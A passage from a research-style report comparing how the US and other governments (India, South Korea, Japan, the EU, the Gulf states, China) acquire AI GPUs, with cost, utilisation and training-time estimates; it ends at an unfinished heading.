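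*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) adds that the centre would have 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the "anchor partner". Neither article mentions Solstice or Oracle, but the number of chips, the site and the supplier match those of Solstice. If they are the same project, the government announced it nine months before asking who would fund it.

The $6 billion would cover 100,000 GB200s in complete racks and leave $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion for everything else. But the plan may now call for a more expensive chip. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said in May 2026 that Solstice would use Vera Rubin GPUs and reach 5,000 exaflops, according to *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, gentic.news' machine-written summary of Nvidia's blog post *Powering the Next American Century*.

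Access to Solstice also depends on the final agreement. The Energy Department promised it to scientists across the country, but Argonne's request also invited organisations to reserve or sponsor capacity. Investors who put in $6 billion will expect computing time, rent or some other return.

CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable level of access for researchers and students, including those at smaller universities. It also wanted smaller institutions to be able to reserve time as a group. Without such rules, a centre on public land could mainly serve organisations that can afford to help fund it.

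Neither machine appears to have opened to researchers by mid-November 2026. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of the year, and Buck said in May that it was being set up. But in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* described both systems as "in the planning stages", and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* described them as in early development. Some of Equinox's hardware could have been at Argonne by then, since a system can be partly installed long before scientists can log in.

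In the meantime, Oracle was to give the department's researchers access to Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in its cloud. Wright said access would begin within a week of the October 2025 announcement. The department did not say how many chips would be available, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing capacity Oracle could replace.

### Lux, the machine that opened first

Lux, a smaller AMD system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was ready sooner. AMD announced in November 2026 that Lux was open to scientists, and an Oak Ridge director called it the "first major addition" to the Energy Department's computing for the Genesis Mission. That description is the best evidence that Equinox had not yet opened.

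Lux has more than 4,000 MI355X GPUs, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Its peak speed of 20 exaflops at 8-bit precision is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. The department announced the machine in late October 2025, and it took just under 13 months to open, about four months longer than Oak Ridge had hoped. Isambard-AI took 20 months from announcement to formal launch.

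Lux also has the clearest terms of any of the new partnerships. Georgia Tourassi, the Oak Ridge director, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory was leasing the system (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026). Oak Ridge operates it and provides the data, space, power and cooling.

The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that about half of Lux's time will go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD. TechRadar says AMD's half is for sale. The Genesis Mission's half provides about 5,000 H100-equivalents on average, nearly as much as all of Isambard-AI. The value of this arrangement depends on the price of the lease.

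Companies have given Genesis projects other help. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) puts partners' contributions of computing and technology at $2.5 billion in the programme's first year. By comparison, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes a $293 million call for research proposals. The $2.5 billion figure may overstate what partners spent, because a company can value spare cloud time at its normal selling price even if providing it costs much less.

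Wright said in May 2026 that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself. It is still acquiring dedicated systems, though. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has chosen HPE to build Mission, a Vera Rubin machine that should begin running classified applications in late 2027.

### Nvidia's gift to the Naval Postgraduate School

In July 2026 Nvidia donated a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs to the Naval Postgraduate School, the navy's graduate university in California. *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company gave it through the school's foundation. The school therefore avoided the competitive tender that a purchase would normally require.

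One estimate, which neither Nvidia nor the school confirmed, valued the system at $15 million. That is more than four times the price SemiAnalysis gave for an earlier Blackwell rack, so the estimate may include the storage, data systems and cooling that three other companies supplied.

Stanciuc calls the rack the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. The claim is probably true only for low-precision AI work, because Nvidia designed these GPUs with little capacity for the high-precision arithmetic that military simulations often need.

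Students and staff will use the machine for teaching and research, including weather prediction. It gives them access to hardware that the intelligence agencies were struggling to obtain, but its 72 GPUs are far too few to ease a shortage across the government. Nvidia benefits too, because officers who learn on its chips and software may prefer them when they later advise on purchases.

### The National AI Research Resource

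The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest American equivalent of Britain's AIRR and is open to researchers from many fields. Britain buys new machines for AIRR, whereas NAIRR has mainly given researchers time on existing computers.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the research at American universities, began a pilot programme in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and other organisations. Public laboratories and universities offered time on their supercomputers, while companies gave cloud credits, software and technical help. Nvidia promised contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. If all $50 million were computing time, it would equal about 1,600 to 2,100 H100s rented for one year at October 2026 prices.

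A federal task force had recommended a much larger programme in January 2023, with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The intelligence agencies' request is about three and a half times that amount. Supporters in Congress proposed the CREATE AI Act to make NAIRR permanent. It did not pass before the session ended in January 2025, and they reintroduced it that year.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported a lasting version of NAIRR. The National Science Foundation then began looking for an organisation to run an operations centre. The centre could make it easier for researchers to apply for computing time and get technical help, but they would still depend on the machines and credits that agencies and companies chose to contribute.

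### Running a model and training one

The intelligence agencies mostly need chips for inference, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have already trained the models. The agencies can begin with a few racks and add more as analysts send more requests. The racks can be in different places, but each must be on a network that can hold secret data.

Training a large model requires many chips in one cluster for weeks or months. If a Blackwell version of Solstice ran at a third of its peak speed, it could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in about five weeks. Equinox would need almost a year, and Lux more than two years. These times assume that one project uses the whole machine, which is unlikely at a laboratory with hundreds of projects.

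Sharing a machine with a company affects training more than inference. A laboratory with half of Lux's computing time can run a small model for its scientists throughout the year. For a large training run, it would need an agreement letting it use all the chips together for long periods, even when AMD's customers wanted them.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Control | Speed | Cost to the government | Dependence on suppliers |
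|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's classified cloud | Amazon owns the chips and agencies rent them | New chips probably arrive in 2027–28 | Rental fees | High, because moving classified work is difficult |
| Argonne partnership | Not settled for Solstice | No sign of either machine opening within a year | Site and staff, with private money for most of the infrastructure | High, because Solstice needs investors as well as chips |
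| Lux lease | Oak Ridge operates it and AMD gets half the time | Just under 13 months | Lease, space, power and cooling | High, because AMD supplies the chips and shares the time |
| Gift to the naval school | The school uses the whole machine | No competitive tender | Mainly running costs | High, because Nvidia decides what to give |
| NAIRR | Each contributor keeps its own machine | Fast when existing machines have free time | Grants and support | Mixed, because public laboratories also contribute |

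Lux has delivered working chips faster than Solstice, the larger Argonne project, perhaps because a 4,000-GPU system fits into an existing laboratory and needs much less money. Solstice needs about 200 megawatts of power and billions of dollars from investors, and the late arrival of either could delay the whole machine.

The intelligence agencies would find it difficult to copy the Lux arrangement. AMD can sell its half of the machine's time to outside customers, but a company could not sell them time on a top-secret network. The government therefore has to pay for almost all of the computing capacity on such a network, either by buying the chips or by renting capacity from Amazon.

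## How have other governments obtained GPUs?

Most governments have to obtain advanced GPUs from American companies, and their programmes differ mainly in who owns the hardware. India leaves ownership to private cloud companies and pays part of their customers' bills. South Korea buys GPUs outright, Japan subsidises cloud companies' purchases, and European countries share the cost of public supercomputers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates work through state-backed companies. China is the exception, because it pushes publicly funded data centres to buy Chinese chips.

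As with companies' orders, the announced totals are far larger than the number of chips in use. India's programme listed more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, but only 7,418 were in use, according to a government letter reported in the press that year. South Korea's national programme is for 260,000 GPUs. The government's share is about 50,000, of which it had received about 21,000 by November 2026.

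### India pays part of the rent

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). The largest share, ₹4,563 crore, is for computing capacity, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

In India, private companies buy the GPUs and the government gives approved users a discount on renting them. The state does not fund the purchases, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The companies include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, and most of their chips come from Nvidia.

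India's electronics ministry, MeitY, opened a tender for suppliers in August 2024. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical review. Each quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could provide. The lowest bidder for each type won a place on the government's list, and the others could join it by matching that price. The government then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's costs, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

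The table lists some of the winning hourly prices for renting one chip. The last two columns assume the full 40% discount and the January 2025 exchange rate.

| Chip | Lowest bid (₹ per hour) | User pays (₹) | User pays ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170 | 102 | 1.18 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 84 | 0.97 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 126 | 1.46 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 38 | 0.44 |
| Nvidia L4 (a small inference chip) | 50 | 30 | 0.35 |

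The H200 is the better chip but cost less than the H100, because a different company made the lowest bid for it. Officials usually quote a single price of about ₹65 an hour. That is probably an average across all types of chip, since the average winning bid was ₹115 and a 40% discount brings it to ₹69. The personal website veda.ng, which collects parliamentary and press figures on the programme, lists prices from a second round in May 2025 of ₹153 for an H100 and ₹323 for a B200, or ₹92 and ₹194 with the full discount.

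MeitY also published each bid's discount from the "market price", but these percentages are unreliable. E2E Networks bid the same hourly rate per chip for one H100 (₹170) as for eight (₹1,360), but the ministry listed the market price as ₹480 for one and ₹11,208 for eight, so the discount appears as 65% in one row and 88% in the next. Rents elsewhere are a better comparison. At the exchange rate of May 2025, ₹153 was about $1.80, slightly below the world price of an H100 in January 2026. World rents then rose, and by October an Indian user with the full discount was paying less than half the world price.

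### Why most of India's GPUs stood idle

India's original target was 10,000 GPUs, but the first round brought in 18,693 and the second 15,640. *India likely to possess 46K graphics processing units in a fortnight* (Aryan, 2025) reported that officials expected about 46,000 by 10 June 2025. The total was 38,231 in March 2026, according to IANS (2026), and passed 45,000 by June 2026. The head of the IndiaAI Mission had forecast about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

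In India's announcements, an "onboarded" GPU is one that a company has agreed to supply at the tender price, and it may not be installed yet. In January 2026 nearly 25,000 of the 38,000 were operational, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Officials described those 25,000 as being in use, but later reports contradict this. veda.ng relays figures from The Economic Times, which cited an IndiaAI letter to the suppliers:

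| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies had committed | 33,099 | 100% |
| Government had assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Users were running | 7,418 | 22% |

TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that a fifth of the GPUs were in use, and the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in October that nearly 80% were idle. These reports may all be based on the same letter, so they do not prove that usage stayed this low all year. But in October a senior official still told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

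TelecomLive blames the idle GPUs on slow installation, slow allocation and users who cannot afford their share of the cost. Rhodium, as summarised by Financial Express, blames weak demand. India's large IT companies prefer global cloud services and mostly deploy AI systems that others have built. Few Indian startups train their own models, and investors give them little money. Most of the idle GPUs had no assigned user, which fits both explanations, because either nobody may have applied for them or officials may not yet have approved the applications.

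The number of approved projects grew from 190 in March to 237 by August. Of the first 190, government bodies ran 78, startups and small businesses 76, and universities and researchers 27. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, equal to about 1,060 GPUs running for a year.

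That total probably leaves out the largest users. The startup Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s for six months to build a language model, which comes to about 18 million GPU-hours. veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam's bill was ₹247 crore, of which the government covered ₹99 crore, or 40%. The full bill works out to ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the tender's six-month price. In return for the subsidy, the government may receive a 1% to 2% stake in the company.

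Paying for use kept the public cost low while usage was low. The IndiaAI Mission spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year and ₹257 crore in the first nine months of its second, according to Hindustan Times' *Parl panel flags delays and underutilisation of funds in AI, chip schemes*. The total, about $32 million, covers all of the mission's work and is less than 3% of its five-year budget. A parliamentary committee criticised the low spending, and the ministry replied that the mission was still setting up its institutions.

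The private companies bore most of the cost of the idle machines, so in October 2026 the government changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and distribute it to users as they apply. Companies may also rent capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices, as they had requested. This could be profitable because H100 rents abroad are well above the Indian tender price.

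The new terms move the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state, and they could be expensive. Over five years, 10,000 GPUs provide 438 million GPU-hours. Buying all of those hours at the earlier average bid of ₹115 an hour would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the mission's whole computing budget. At the B200's price, it would cost ₹14,150 crore. The government would need a large discount for the long commitment, money from the mission's planned second phase, or a contract that covers only some of the hours.

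The Indian government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for its own use. It will go in a state data centre in Delhi and handle work that must stay on government-owned hardware. If the 1.1 exaflops figure is for 8-bit precision, the system is equivalent to about 560 H100s.

### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs

On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia announced a programme to supply GPUs to Korea. *Nvidia to deliver 260,000 AI GPUs to Korea* (Park, 2025) lists 50,000 GPUs each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group, and 60,000 for Naver, the country's largest internet company. Deliveries are scheduled to run until 2030.

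The government's share is therefore less than a fifth. The companies are buying the other 210,000 for their own businesses, such as Samsung's chip factories and Hyundai's work on self-driving cars. An official put the price at about ₩100 million per GPU. At that price, all 260,000 would cost about ₩26 trillion, and the state would pay about ₩5 trillion.

South Korea had begun buying before the summit. In May 2025 it approved ₩1.46 trillion ($993 million) for 13,000 GPUs, and the first batch arrived in December (Kwen, 2025, *First batch of Nvidia GPUs arrive in Korea*). Three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, house the chips in their data centres. The approved sum comes to about $76,000 per GPU, more than one and a half times SemiAnalysis's estimate for a Blackwell GPU in a complete rack. The Korean figure probably includes networking, installation and some of the cloud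 companies' other costs.

Using existing data centres saved the government from having to construct its own, and the chips reached users quickly. In February 2026 it began distributing about 10,000 GPUs, starting with 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s. Applicants had to compete in a public call. The Korea Herald's *Korea begins rollout of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs under 260,000-unit plan* sets out what the winners pay:

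- Universities and public research institutes pay nothing.
- Companies and private research organisations pay 5% to 10% of the market price.
- Companies led by young entrepreneurs get a further 50% off.

Renting a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in September 2026. A Korean startup would pay 34 to 68 cents an hour, about 5% to 10% of that rent, and a startup with a young founder would pay half as much. In India, startups pay 60% of the tender price after the discount. The difference in discounts may help explain why the Indian chips attracted fewer users, though the two countries also differ in how many companies train models.

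The government reserved another 6,120 B200s for national projects, mainly a competition to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. Some developers in the competition supply their own chips, including SK Telecom, which trained its entry on up to 1,536 H200s.

By November 2026 the South Korean government had received about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it is buying directly and expected the other 14,000 in early 2027, according to Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on a statement by the Korean science minister. The ministry converts other chips to B200 equivalents based on their computing power, so the number of physical GPUs may differ. In computing power, 21,000 B200s equal about 48,000 H100s, nearly nine times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI.

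Some of these chips may not have been working. HeadTopics' *South Korea Confirms 10,000 Nvidia GPUs Delivered Despite Controversy* quotes the vice minister confirming that the 10,000 from the 2025 budget were in use. There is less information about the companies' purchases. In July 2026, Air Street Press found 4,000 working GPUs in standalone Blackwell systems at Naver and about 1,000 at SK Telecom, and still classed the 260,000 as a future programme.

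The remaining 15,000 of the government's 50,000 GPUs will come through the National AI Computing Center, which the state is setting up with private investors and plans to equip by 2028. Two tenders for the center failed in 2025 because no company bid. The original terms gave the state a 51% stake and could have required the private partners to buy out that stake later. After the government reduced its stake and dropped the buyout requirement, a group led by Samsung SDS applied.

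Dependence on a single supplier became a practical concern on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. South Korea's science ministry met Nvidia the next morning. CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia will keep GPU pledges after Huang's resignation* reports that Nvidia confirmed it would still supply all 260,000 GPUs. The ministry was also discussing prices and delivery dates with Nvidia's Korean office. Nvidia plans new prices from early 2027, when the 14,000 GPUs are due, and South Korea will avoid an increase on those chips only if its contracts already fix the price.

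The South Korean government hopes Korean-designed AI chips will eventually reduce its reliance on Nvidia, and says public bodies will adopt them first. One of its joint projects with Nvidia will connect Korean chips to Nvidia's systems, so the two could work side by side.

### Japan subsidises cloud companies

Japan also relies on private data centres, but it helps pay for the chips. A 2022 economic security law lets ministries subsidise the supply of goods that the government considers critical, including cloud services. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can cover up to half the cost of an approved project.

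The first large award, in June 2023, went to Sakura Internet, an Osaka cloud company. It planned to spend ¥13.5 billion on a service with about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, and METI agreed to pay ¥6.8 billion of that. The planned spending was about $48,000 per GPU at that year's exchange rate, including other equipment.

In April 2024, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry offered up to ¥72.5 billion to five companies: Sakura, KDDI, GMO Internet, Highreso and Rutilea. Sakura received ¥50.1 billion of this and used it to expand its plan to about 10,000 GPUs by March 2028. SoftBank received a separate award of up to ¥42.1 billion in May. The 2024 awards totaled roughly $740 million.

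Sakura and SoftBank own the subsidised chips and sell time on them to companies and researchers at commercial prices. A separate Japanese programme, GENIAC, pays part of selected AI developers' computing costs. Users outside GENIAC benefit from the chip subsidy only if the extra supply lowers prices or makes a domestic GPU available when foreign clouds have none.

Air Street Press lists 4,000 working B200s at SoftBank, more than a third of the number Sakura plans. Researchers can also use ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 H200s that opened in January 2025. A national research institute runs it, so Japan has subsidized private clouds while continuing its older practice of providing public supercomputers.

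The subsidy limits the state's risk because a company must put up at least half the money and will lose it if nobody rents the chips. But the state pays its half whether or not customers come. In India, by contrast, the government paid almost nothing for a GPU while it sat idle, before changing the terms in October 2026.

### Europe shares the cost of supercomputers

European Union countries buy their largest supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU created in 2018. EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of a top-end machine, and the host country or group of countries pays the rest and provides the building. Each side can then allocate computing time roughly in proportion to what it paid.

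JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest so far. EuroHPC provided half of its €500 million budget, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided a quarter each. The French company Eviden and the German company ParTec won the contract in October 2023, and the government opened the machine in September 2025. Its main section has 23,536 GH200s, the chip that Isambard-AI also uses.

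JUPITER's budget works out at about €21,000 per chip, including several years of operation. Isambard-AI cost £41,300 per chip, more than twice as much. JUPITER's size probably lowered its cost per chip, and the two budgets include different extras, so the gap does not prove that one buyer got a much better price for the GPUs themselves.

Researchers apply for time on EuroHPC machines and pay nothing if their project is selected. The EU has also set up "AI Factories" at 19 of its supercomputing sites, which offer startups and small companies free computing time and technical help. Some of these will install new machines for AI, including 1HealthAI, a $97 million health research project in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. Its chips had not been named when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recorded the project in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

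National governments buy smaller systems too. The Helios supercomputer in Kraków has 440 GH200s and 24 H100s, and a 2024 expansion of a French national supercomputer added 112 AMD chips. Researchers can use both, but neither is nearly large enough for a frontier training run.

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It wanted a €20 billion fund to support them, with companies as the main investors. The chips for one site, like Amazon's 100,000 federal GPUs, would cost more than $4 billion, not counting the building and its power supply. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for sites in 16 countries.

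An expression of interest did not commit anyone to build. The EU had to change EuroHPC's founding rules before it could support gigafactories, and it did so in early 2026. Choosing the sites and finding investors came after that. Europe's 400,000 to 500,000 planned gigafactory chips are therefore at a much earlier stage than South Korea's order. Even the lower number is about 17 times as many chips as JUPITER has.

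### The Gulf's state-backed companies

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. The United States approved 35,000 Blackwell GPUs for Humain in November 2025, about 6% of the 600,000 GPUs it may eventually install. In July 2026, Air Street Press listed Humain among the programmes that were still only announced or being installed, although some of its chips had already reached Saudi Arabia.

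Humain sells computing power to other companies, so its GPUs are a business investment for the Saudi state more than a service for the country's researchers. Its customers include the American video startup Luma AI, and xAI agreed in 2025 to use a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain would build. Humain negotiates prices with its customers.

The United Arab Emirates works mostly through G42, an AI company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family. In November 2025, G42 received US approval for up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. It is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, could power at most about 96,000 GB200s. Much of this capacity will serve American companies, which gives the US government a reason to approve the chips. It also means that the UAE's government and companies will control only some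 of the GPUs in the country.

The Abu Dhabi government has a smaller system for its own work, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists as operational with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The American company Oracle runs the cloud service on infrastructure from G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement pays for the service and wants sensitive data to stay in Abu Dhabi.

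### China's push for domestic chips

China also uses public money to obtain computing power, but its government is trying to replace foreign suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon benefit most.

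This policy applies to public purchases. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could still seek Nvidia chips when US and Chinese rules allowed it, though Chinese officials also discouraged them from buying the H20. The US decision in 2026 to approve some sales of better chips therefore does little for a state-funded centre in China if the Chinese government still excludes those chips.

Local governments in China subsidise the use of domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount covers part of the cost of switching. Cities also give companies vouchers towards renting computing capacity. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million)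 for them in 2025.

No reliable national count exists of the chips that public bodies in China have bought. Hundreds of local governments and state companies have planned data centres, and they often announce capacity in exaflops without naming the chip. Many centres had trouble finding users. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity stood idle. Some centres were in places with cheap power but slow connections to customers, and others had hardware that was poorly suited to inference.

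China has idle capacity, as India does, but for different reasons. Many Chinese data centres were built in the hope that demand would follow, while India's companies already had cloud businesses and listed their GPUs in a government scheme. China's ban could also leave more capacity idle for a time, because users must adapt their programs to Huawei's chips, but data centres that switch no longer depend on US government decisions.

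### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026 and updated in August with data up to June, lists 185 projects like these. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. About 59% of the projects are infrastructure, 32% are models and 9% are data.

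Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Their reasons differ by country and include security, economic growth and AI systems that handle local languages well. Many governments also worry about relying on the United States and China, which together host about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

Most of the projects still rely on foreign technology. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects, or about 49 of roughly 109. The true figure is probably higher, because some entries do not name a chip. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

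The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. New projects often have not chosen a supplier yet, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more countries are relying on domestic suppliers. For example, 1HealthAI's listed partners are all Spanish or European, but the project will still need a chip supplier.

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all investment disclosed in the index, and the ten largest investors for about 90%. CNAS warns that these totals combine plans and statements of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. CNAS often cannot tell from its source documents which stage a sum has reached, so it cannot separate them consistently.

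India's AI mission has an approved budget of ₹10,372 crore, but the agency running it had received only ₹401 crore by February 2026, according to veda.ng. A spending total based on the budget would be about 26 times as large as one based on the money received. JUPITER's €500 million, by contrast, paid for a machine that is running.

A budget may also cover much more than computing power. The index lists $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which would be about $885,000 for each of its 4,000 GPUs. At SemiAnalysis's price, complete racks with that many Blackwells would cost less than $200 million. The $3.54 billion equals AED 13 billion, the amount Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its entire digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so the entry seems to assign the whole strategy's budget to one cloud service.

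CNAS sometimes separates the two. For a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, it lists a grant of about $4.2 million in its index and notes that the wider £58 million partnership is not the project's budget. But a few countries make up most of the total, so an error of several billion dollars in one large entry would matter far more than careful treatment of a hundred small ones.

Japan's high position probably also depends on broad plans. METI's 2024 cloud subsidies were worth less than a quarter of the Abu Dhabi entry alone. In November 2024 the Japanese government promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for AI and semiconductors by the financial year 2030, much of it for chip factories. If the index includes part of that promise, Japan's total is a better measure of its plans than of its GPU supply.

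Counting projects has the opposite weakness, because a 112-chip section of a French supercomputer counts as much as a 23,536-chip machine in Germany. The index is most useful for showing which governments have started programmes and which companies supply them, but it cannot show how much computing power those governments have obtained.

### How the programmes compare

The table gives the latest figures for each programme and separates plans from chips that have arrived. The South Korean row covers only the government's share.

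| Government | Who buys the chips | Planned or announced | Delivered or working | Public money | Users and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Private cloud companies | About 100,000 by the end of 2026 | More than 45,000 listed; 7,418 in use at the last count | ₹4,563 crore budgeted for computing, little of it spent by early 2026 | Startups, researchers and public bodies pay about 60% of the tender price |
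| South Korea | The state, with cloud companies as hosts | 50,000, including 14,000 due in early 2027 | About 21,000 received; at least 10,000 in use | ₩1.46 trillion for the first 13,000 | Free for universities; 5–10% of the market price for companies |
| Japan | Cloud companies, with subsidies of up to half | About 10,000 at Sakura by March 2028 | 4,000 B200s at SoftBank | Up to ¥114.6 billion in the 2024 awards | Cloud customers pay commercial prices |
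| European Union | EuroHPC and host countries | 400,000–500,000 in gigafactories | 23,536 at JUPITER, the largest machine | €500 million for JUPITER | Free for selected researchers and small companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Up to 600,000 | Some delivered, no full count; 35,000 approved in 2025 | Capital from the sovereign wealth fund | Companies pay negotiated prices |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 and its partners | 1 gigawatt at Stargate UAE | More than 4,000 in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | $3.54 billion, apparently for a wider programme | Government departments and foreign AI companies; prices not published |
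| China | State-funded data centres, from Chinese designers | No national total | No national total | Local vouchers and cheaper electricity | Local companies pay a reduced rent |

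## Do chip purchases decide who can train a frontier model?

Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 GPUs and could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it a year and a half, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need a month. Few governments or companies can buy that many chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while owning hardly any, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bigger obstacle for a newcomer is getting enough computing power to test ideas before the final run and serve customers after it.

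### How long a training run takes

The length of a run depends on its size and on how fast the cluster works:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is half its speed at 8-bit. In a large training run, the chips might average 40% of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, 5,400 GPUs do about 2.16 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 46 million seconds, or 536 days.

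| Cluster | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 GPUs (Isambard-AI) | 54 days | 536 days | 7.3 years |
| 23,500 GPUs (JUPITER) | 12 days | 123 days | 1.7 years |
| 100,000 GPUs | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 200,000 GPUs (Colossus 1 in 2025) | 1.4 days | 14 days | 72 days |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine. If the chips reached 30% of their peak, the 536-day run would take 714 days, and at 50% it would take 429. Training partly at 8-bit precision could shorten the run further.

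The total FLOP needed to train a model is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

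The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its December 2024 model, V3, to check both formulas. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, for about 54 days. The chips therefore ran at about 34% of their 16-bit peak, close to the 40% assumed above. Isambard-AI could have done the same run in less than three weeks.

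Another drawback of a very long run is that training methods improve while it is under way. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A team that started the 10²⁶ run on 5,400 GPUs today would finish in 536 days. A second team with an identical cluster could wait a year, train an equally good model in 179 days and finish only about a week after the first, having used its cluster for a third as long.

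### The argument that only a few companies can compete

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that chips determine who can compete. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier. Another increase of the same size would bring the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars, which Belfield thought no university, startup or open-source group could raise.

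Such a run would take about 290 days even on the largest machine that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for 2030, assuming the machine ran at 40% of its peak speed. That system would have $200 billion of hardware and a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² operations a second.

Belfield assumed that models would keep improving mainly through more computing power and data. He acknowledged that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread a training run across many sites.

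Developing a leading model already costs too much for most companies. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost at several billion dollars. Hundreds of AI startups have raised at least $100 million, but only five companies have been able to spend billions on models, and three have had little success. Meta, for example, has never produced a leading general-purpose model, which the article attributes to frequent changes of leadership. Spending on chips seems necessary at this level, but Meta's experience shows it is not enough.

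### How much the leading developers use

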